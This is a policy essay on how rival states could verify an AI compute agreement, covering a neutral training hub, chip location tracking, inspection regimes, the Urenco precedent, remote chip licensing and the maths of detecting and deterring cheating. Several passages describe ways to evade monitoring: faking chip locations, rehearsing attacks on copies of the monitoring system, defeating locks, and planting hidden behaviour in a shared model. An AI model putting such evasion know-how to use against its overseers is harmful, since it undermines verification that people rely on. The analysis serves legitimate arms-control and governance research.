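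The searches may be the hardest part. Llama 3.1's weights, at 810 gigabytes, would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

### Training somewhere else

Even perfect monitoring would cover only the hub's 100,000 chips, and the records would look the same whether China's chips elsewhere were serving customers or training a forbidden model. The estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power implies that China had the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. A Chinese share of 50,000 chips at the hub would be 2.5% of that total.

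How much monitoring A and B need outside the hub depends on what they promise. If they promise only that the models they build at the hub will pass certain tests, the hub can provide most of the evidence. If they promise not to train large models anywhere else, they also need chip registries, searches for undeclared sites and inspections at home. Harack and colleagues discuss such an agreement, in which states would pursue the riskiest AI in a single shared project and ban it everywhere else.

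A hub could still make monitoring easier overall, because every chip the rivals move there is one fewer to watch at home. But someone could take a model trained legally at the hub and use it as the starting point for secret work, which is a good reason to keep the weights there.

### Why pooling is easier to verify than rules

A hub involves both pooling, which Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today, and rules about computing, which they think need years of work first.

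Pooling is easier because states have routinely set up institutions to solve shared problems for decades, and these normally show their members enough to prove that nobody is misusing the money or equipment. Most dealt with fairly low stakes, but Harack and colleagues cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries central to its members' security and prosperity under common control. Members of a pooled AI project could count the chips, read the accounts and put their own staff in the building.

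Rules about computing are harder to verify because satellites and spies cannot reliably reveal everything a rival's data centre computes. The rival has to cooperate, using equipment that both sides trust. Adding new security features to advanced chips would take years and might require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Recording devices outside the chips could be ready much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work, but somebody still has to build, test and install them. The neutral data centre also needs protection against the best state hackers, and Harack and colleagues know of no public solution. They still believe that builders could start on such a facility immediately.

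The assessment of pooling seems somewhat too favourable if it covers a project that trains leading models. Harack and colleagues say such a project needs rules about how its staff create and use AI, and they refer to the methods for verifying computing rules as a way to enforce them. Members could confirm today that 100,000 chips had arrived and that nobody had removed them, but they could be much less certain that one member's engineers had not added a hidden behaviour to the shared model.

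### Whose inspectors?

States can inspect each other or leave inspection to an institution. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines past practice using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

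The percentages seem to count mechanisms rather than treaties, since no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer gives 4.9%. A few treaties with many mechanisms could strongly influence the result. The pattern is still plausible, because mutual inspections can work between two states but not among 100, and a rival finds it harder to dismiss an institution's findings as political.

The closest bilateral precedent for a hub is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, in Russia, and watched for banned missiles in every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is encouraging evidence that rivals will accept each other's inspectors at sensitive sites for years. However, inspectors at a hub would have a harder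 task, because a stolen model can fit on a device small enough to carry out in a pocket.

For two rivals at a neutral hub, the parties' own inspectors seem a better choice than an institution's. Each side then relies on people it trained and instruments it made, and the neutral institution only has to run the building. A prover worried about its secrets may prefer inspection through an intermediary, but Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to want direct inspection because it gives them more reliable information. With a dozen owners, a permanent inspectorate would be more practical. A hub also needs a lot of remote monitoring, which institutional inspectors in the treaty data used eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

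Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for a multilateral AI treaty. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to request one. States have been reluctant to demand inspections of anyone with a powerful patron. However, false alarms would also trigger costly inspections. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree beforehand on a series of investigations, each revealing a little more, until they can tell a fault from a violation.

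Recruitment could be a problem for either kind of inspection. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of senior engineers working on the most advanced AI at $500,000 to $3 million. At $1 million each, 50 such engineers would cost $50 million a year, which is a lot for an arms control body but less than 2% of the price of 100,000 H100s.

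### Urenco: sharing the product without the technology

Uranium enrichment is a useful precedent because several states have shared a dangerous technology for half a century. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotopes, can raise that share to the few per cent that power stations generally need or to the far higher levels needed for weapons.

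In March 1969, British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed to set up a joint enrichment company, Urenco. The first German plant was to be in the Netherlands for political reasons, according to a history by WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that the 1970 Treaty of Almelo created a Joint Committee of the three governments, which must agree unanimously on matters such as a sale of shares or a plant in a new country. The British and Dutch states each still own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest.

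Joint ownership and a committee of governments failed to prevent a serious theft of centrifuge technology within a few years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner, and he gained access to the technology there in the first half of the 1970s (Nuclear Engineering International's *tracking the technology*). Secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran used the technology he stole.

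The governments later tightened security, and by the 1990s they shared a system for protecting data, supported by counterintelligence agencies. They also put the centrifuge designs and the plants under separate companies. Under the Treaty of Cardiff, signed with France in 2005, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) owns the designs. Urenco and a French company own ETC equally and run plants with its machines, but in principle each plant is a "black box" whose inner workings are closed even to its operator. A committee of the four governments oversees the secrets, and shareholders have no seat on it.

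The United States has been a host on these terms since 2010, when Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico under a 1992 agreement. American power stations can buy the enriched uranium, but the centrifuge designs stay secret from almost everyone in the country. Hibbs and Rengifo mention limited exceptions for a few people at Urenco's American subsidiary and at the American nuclear regulator, which had to confirm that the plant was safe.

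A hub could copy this arrangement. The weights and training methods would correspond to the centrifuges, and the model's answers to the fuel. The neutral host could receive a guaranteed supply of answers in return for its land and electricity, without ever getting the weights. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) considers black boxes a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it. A contributor to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) was much more critical of Urenco as a model, asking, "has there been a bigger disaster for nonproliferation?" Both judgements are fair, because the worst leak came before the present rules, but that one leak was enough to spread the technology.

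The New Mexico plant also shows how hard it is to control how a product is used. The 1992 agreement allows only "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" for the plant, its uranium and any special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that others make with that uranium. An American reactor can use the fuel to generate electricity and make tritium for warheads at the same time. Tritium is not special nuclear material. Garvey (2012), in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, found that a narrow reading of the agreement allows this use, while a broad reading forbids it but might also forbid selling electricity to a military base. The American energy department avoided the dispute by using only American uranium and technology to make tritium. States at a hub would face a similar question if somebody used the answers of the hub's model to train a military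 model.

The comparison fails in several ways. A power station uses up its fuel, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit and run them for years. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is. The black box also solves an easier problem, because it only has to keep operators and customers away from the centrifuges. A hub has to keep each rival's methods secret from the other while still letting the other check the work.

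Most importantly, Urenco's founders were allies. In June 2026, Britain, whose submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, asked the company to help it produce nuclear fuel for defence. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the treaties forbid Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs but do not stop Britain from building a separate military plant with the same technology. The partners could block the supply of centrifuges through their votes in ETC. The Dutch government chose not to object and told parliament that the plan contributes to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. A rival would be unlikely to give that answer, so a hub's founding agreement would need to settle whether either side may use what it learns there for its armed forces.

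## Why would rival states accept the monitoring and rely on it?

A state that opens its data centres to a rival's instruments takes a risk that it has little reason to accept unless it gets similar access in return. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation can last if the players expect to meet again and each can tell when the other has cheated. States agreed to ban chemical weapons only once they had found a way to verify the ban, which took decades. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that expects advanced AI to decide wars will presumably want verification too.

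Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give fear of attack as a reason to accept inspectors. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for AI dominance, by hacking its data centres or, at worst, bombing them. A state could make a site a less likely target by letting inspectors confirm that it serves only ordinary customers. But the same threat also gives owners a reason to hide their data centres.

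### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced chip that the American government had recently let the company sell in China again. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator told Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" (a backdoor is a hidden way into a device) and provide supporting documents. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) said the aim was to protect Chinese users' data. None of these accounts reports that anyone had found a backdoor.

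Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that a built-in off switch would help hackers, and compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the customer controls.

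That distinction is sensible, but Nvidia blurred it by later deciding to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking software. China also cannot easily check Nvidia's denial, since Ilhan and colleagues found gaps in every technique for protecting chips during manufacture.

Supporters of tracking respond that locating a chip doesn't require control over it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the American bill, explains that timing a chip's replies would show its position to within about 50 miles. This would not reveal what the chip was computing or let anyone switch it off. Companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

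This reply is good on the timing method but weaker on what might follow. The CAIS Action Fund says the bill forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in forbidden places. Its later outline would allow automatic shutdown after failed checks, once engineers had thoroughly validated the system. Chinese officials therefore had some basis for connecting tracking with shutdown. An owner could reduce the risk by passing the landmark's messages through its own computer and blocking everything except a short question and a signed answer. That would not protect against a hidden flaw that someone could trigger another way.

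China probably had concerns besides security. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had told a range of firms to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The next day, SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) and other reports described trackers that American authorities had hidden in shipments, which probably added to China's security concerns. Yet in January 2026, China let three of its largest technology companies buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

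Tang and Tran (*A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026) judged that the H200 sales did not appear to change China's drive to build its own AI hardware. So China seems to be weighing its fear of foreign chips, its need for computing power and its support for domestic chipmakers. Better guarantees about tracking would ease that fear, but China would still want its own chip industry.

### Who should run the landmarks?

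A dishonest landmark server can harm either the verifier or the prover. It can report a falsely short response time, which hides a distant chip from the verifier, or a falsely long one, which stops an honest prover from showing that its chip is where it should be. Each side therefore has reason to distrust landmarks run by the other.

| Who runs the landmarks | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where this might be enough |
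|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's vendor | It already has the software and a record of the chips' keys | Its government can demand the data, and strict checks may cost it sales | Exports to friendly countries |
| One state | That state can trust the times | The other side can't refute a false accusation | Export licences |
| Both rivals | Each can trust its own measurements | Their results may conflict | An agreement between two states |
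| A neutral body | It can help settle a conflict | Either rival may hack it or put pressure on it | A treaty with many members |

It seems best for each rival to run its own landmarks, with a few neutral ones to help settle disputes. The verifier needs only one honest landmark near the site. The prover could put its own timing device beside that landmark to have evidence if the verifier reported a false delay. At about $25,000 a year per landmark, two sets of 20 would cost about $1 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips.

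If each rival runs half of the landmarks and the two halves disagree, a method that works by outvoting a dishonest minority cannot show which half is right. Requiring every landmark to confirm a location would create another problem, because any one operator could block confirmation, and so could an attacker who disabled a single landmark. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem with servers that license chips to run. If five parties must all approve a license, each has a veto, and an attacker can stop all licensing by destroying one party's key.

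### Could the locations help an attacker?

An exact address could help an enemy aim a missile or plan a cyberattack. Harack and colleagues expect this to worry armed forces much more than businesses. The objection is fairly weak for a large commercial data centre, because satellites can already find the building and timed replies reveal only a rough region. A state loses no secrecy from a check if its rivals' intelligence agencies already know everything the check would reveal.

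Military chips are a harder case. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping them in sealed, movable data centres at secret addresses. They also suggest that states train models only at large, known sites and run finished models in the hidden ones. If a state then began to leave the agreement, its rival could attack its training sites but would probably miss many of the machines that state needed for war, so neither side would gain as much from striking first. The arrangement depends on both states believing that training shifts the balance of power and inference does not. That assumption looks less safe now that finished models do a growing share of AI research.

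Hendrycks and colleagues propose accepting that the sites are vulnerable and building large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. A neutral state hosting a training hub would still have to accept that it might become a target in someone else's conflict.

### What might inspectors learn?

According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The biological weapons ban has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

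The best protection against spying is to limit what inspectors can take away, as a hub's sealed test system would. Microsoft and Huawei already accept a version of this by letting governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. Cankaya adds that the inspected party could insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another, so that a spy would have to corrupt or deceive the whole team.

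Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors that would read code on site and report only a verdict. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Unlike a person, an AI inspector can be wiped afterwards, but both sides would first need to be confident that it contained no hidden instructions.

A prover can also protect secrets by committing to its records now and letting the verifier test them months later, when the methods in them may be less valuable. Harack and colleagues note that verifiers prefer short delays, since a prover that is cheating can continue until the verifier checks. The parties therefore have to agree on how long to delay testing, which depends on how quickly a violation could do harm.

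### When does monitoring deter a secret cheat?

Monitoring does not have to catch every violation. Cankaya takes a condition from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell for a party that will cheat only if it can stay hidden. Monitoring deters it when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the gain is 10 and the cost is 40, in the same units, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%.

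Weak checks can reach that level if they are repeated. A check that catches a continuing violation 3% of the time has a 26% chance of catching it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.97^10). This calculation assumes the checks are independent. Cankaya warns that a state could secretly practise its attack on a copy of the monitoring system, and a trick that defeats one check might then defeat all ten.

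The condition also assumes that a state caught cheating keeps what it gained. If detection comes early enough to deny the gain, the state gets 10 only when it escapes detection, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls to 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Early detection matters much more when the gain is large. If the gain is 100 and the loss from being caught is 40, even certain detection would not deter a state that keeps the gain, but a 71% chance is enough if detection comes in time to deny it. A state that expects one secret training run to bring lasting military superiority may accept almost any punishment afterwards, so the monitoring has to reveal the run while somebody can still stop it.

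Nobody can measure these gains and losses precisely, and a government's decision to cheat depends on its own estimate of them. If it doubts that its partners would ever impose sanctions, it will expect to lose almost nothing by cheating, however good the sensors are.

### False alarms and disputed causes

An alarm rarely shows what caused it, so a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction. Cankaya gives the example of a record that no longer matches its cryptographic commitment. Someone may have altered the record, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case.

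Suppose the system detects half of all violations, but the partners can prove the cause, and therefore punish the cheater, in only 40% of those cases. Any given violation then has a 20% chance of being punished, below the 25% needed in the example. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in cyberattacks, which are common partly because victims often can't tell who attacked them.

Punishing every alarm would not solve this, because honest states would be punished too. Deterrence depends on how much cheating raises a state's risk of punishment. If an honest state had a 15% chance of being punished by mistake, a cheating state would have to face a chance of more than 40% to be deterred.

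Very few alarms may also be genuine. If a hub runs 1,000 checks a year and 1% of them give false alarms, the partners must investigate about ten false alarms a year. If there is a 10% chance that somebody cheats in a given year, and a 50% chance that the cheating sets off an alarm, only about one alarm in 200 is genuine. Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the verifier treats every fault as a deliberate violation, and cites the mistaken certainty about Iraq's weapons as a warning.

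Cankaya leaves open the details of the staged investigation that would settle such cases. For a hub, it might contain these steps:

1. Before the agreement takes effect, both sides test the system together and record how often each known fault occurs.
2. After an alarm, the system repeats the check, and the operator preserves the logs and leaves the hardware untouched. If the alarm concerns location, the verifier compares readings over several days, traces the network route and asks the internet provider about changes.
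3. The operator explains the alarm by a fixed deadline and supplies repair records.
4. If doubts remain, a sealed computer system tests the disputed records and reports only the result.
5. Inspectors from both sides examine the hardware together.
6. A panel decides by a final deadline whether the cause was a fault or a violation. Refusing access counts as a violation, and the agreement limits how many alarms may stay unexplained.

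The last step will probably be the hardest to negotiate. A panel with equal numbers from each side may deadlock, and a neutral chair would have great power over both sides. A limit on unexplained alarms would at least prevent a state from attributing them to chance every month.

### When a host openly takes the chips

A government that has decided to break an agreement openly doesn't care about being detected. Cameras can show soldiers entering the building but can't stop them. Harack and colleagues argue that every verification scheme has to account for the host seizing the site, because a host can always do so by force.

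Suppose a host takes 100,000 accelerators, each delivering 4×10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's maximum speed. It wants to complete a run of 5×10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in late 2025:

100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 operations per second

5×10^26 / (4×10^19) = 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The partners would have less than five months to notice, agree on a response and make it work. Nuclear inspectors call a similar interval the breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. For the hub, this interval depends heavily on what else the host has and what the partners can withhold.

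| Situation | Time the host needs |
|---|---|
| It trains a new model on the seized chips alone | 145 days |
| It adds 50,000 similar chips of its own | 96 days |
| It finds a half-trained model and continues the run | 72 days |
| It finds a finished model and fine-tunes it with 10^25 operations | 3 days |
| Its neighbours cut off half the site's electricity, and computing falls in proportion | 289 days |
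| The partners had split the chips equally among four countries, and one seizes its share | 579 days |

The host could seize model weights stored at the hub, and these can matter more than the chips. The partners could encrypt the weights and keep the keys in other countries, or reserve the right to wipe the machines. Wiping would deny the host the head start the weights would give it, but the host would still have the chips, and someone would have to order the wipe before soldiers reached the control room.

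Withholding spare accelerators would do little, because at the low replacement rate of 0.45% a year, only about 180 of the 100,000 chips would need replacing in 145 days. Network equipment and cooling pumps also fail, and the host might struggle more to replace foreign engineers than to find parts. Cutting the power could work faster, but the host usually controls the supply, so this is an option only where much of the electricity or fuel comes from abroad.

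Of the measures in the table, dividing the hub among four countries gives the partners the most time, though they would need four sets of guards and inspectors. A host that seized its own quarter would also lose access to the other three-quarters of the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they might escalate, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Such a warning might deter a small host acting alone. It is much less reassuring if the host has nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, because the response could then do more harm than the training run.

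### Would a host accept foreign permission?

Remote licensing could stop seized chips without an attack. Each chip would need a signed licence to keep running at full speed, and the partners would stop issuing licences after a seizure. A 30-day licence issued just before the seizure would still allow about 10^26 operations, a fifth of the run. A seven-day licence would allow 2.4×10^25, 24 times the limit MIRI's draft treaty sets for training a new model. Shorter licences would protect better but make a compliant hub more vulnerable to a network failure.

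The lock also has to withstand the host's engineers. Harack and colleagues think that those engineers might easily get around simple locks on racks, but that locks built into the chips could be extremely hard to defeat. Built-in locks would take years to introduce.

The political objection may be harder to overcome than the technical one. A host that depends on foreign licences could lose its hospitals' AI services in an unrelated trade dispute or if a hacker disables the licensing server. Ansari thinks many states will refuse to give anyone this much leverage and rates remote shutdown as politically speculative. The nuclear comparison supports their objection, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with states' consent and can't switch off their power stations.

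Governments could share the authority, so that only a majority of them could stop the chips, but Ansari found no detailed design for this. Two rivals might each agree to let the other license its chips, because neither could stop the other's work without risking its own. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence. A neutral host with no chips to license in return would have much less reason to agree, unless the licences covered only the hub and not its own data centres.

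### What satisfies a supplier and what satisfies a rival

A commercial supplier wants to know whether customers are breaking the terms of sale, so IAPS defines verification for export controls as establishing this "with a high degree of confidence". Rival states must also consider how a wrong conclusion would affect their security.

| | Commercial supplier | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Likely cheat | A reseller or customer who wants to make money | A government working with its companies and best hackers |
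| Hardware the verifier can trust | The supplier's own chips and keys | Only devices that its own side made |
| Acceptable failure | Some lost chips, if smuggling becomes unprofitable | Too little hidden computing to change the balance of power |
| Response to an alarm | An audit, then an end to deliveries | An agreed investigation, then sanctions or withdrawal |
| Time available | Until the next shipment | Until a forbidden run is complete |

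Ansari distinguishes attackers in a similar way. Companies that want to avoid rules will mostly alter software. Well-funded criminals may also extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use. States can open individual chips and edit their circuits, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive, so the greater danger is that they tamper with the chips' design or manufacture. Ansari concludes that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating cost companies and criminals more than compliance and leaves evidence when a state interferes.

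That standard seems reasonable for location checks on large clusters. To fake the location of 10,000 chips, a state would have to extract 10,000 keys or find a flaw that all the chips share. But a rival that followed Cankaya and trusted no processor from the other side still could not rely on the chips. The same location check could therefore satisfy the American authority in the hypothetical Johor case but be only supporting evidence at the hub.

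Rivals still have to accept some uncertainty. When US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 missile treaty, he told senators, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". How much uncertainty rivals can tolerate depends on scale. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a perfect system covers 80% of a state's chips. If the owner of the Johor cluster kept the other 20% of its 10,000 chips outside the system, those 2,000 chips would need almost 20 years to complete a run of 5×10^26 operations. If China had the equivalent of 2 million H100s, the same unmonitored share, 400,000, could complete the run in 36 days.
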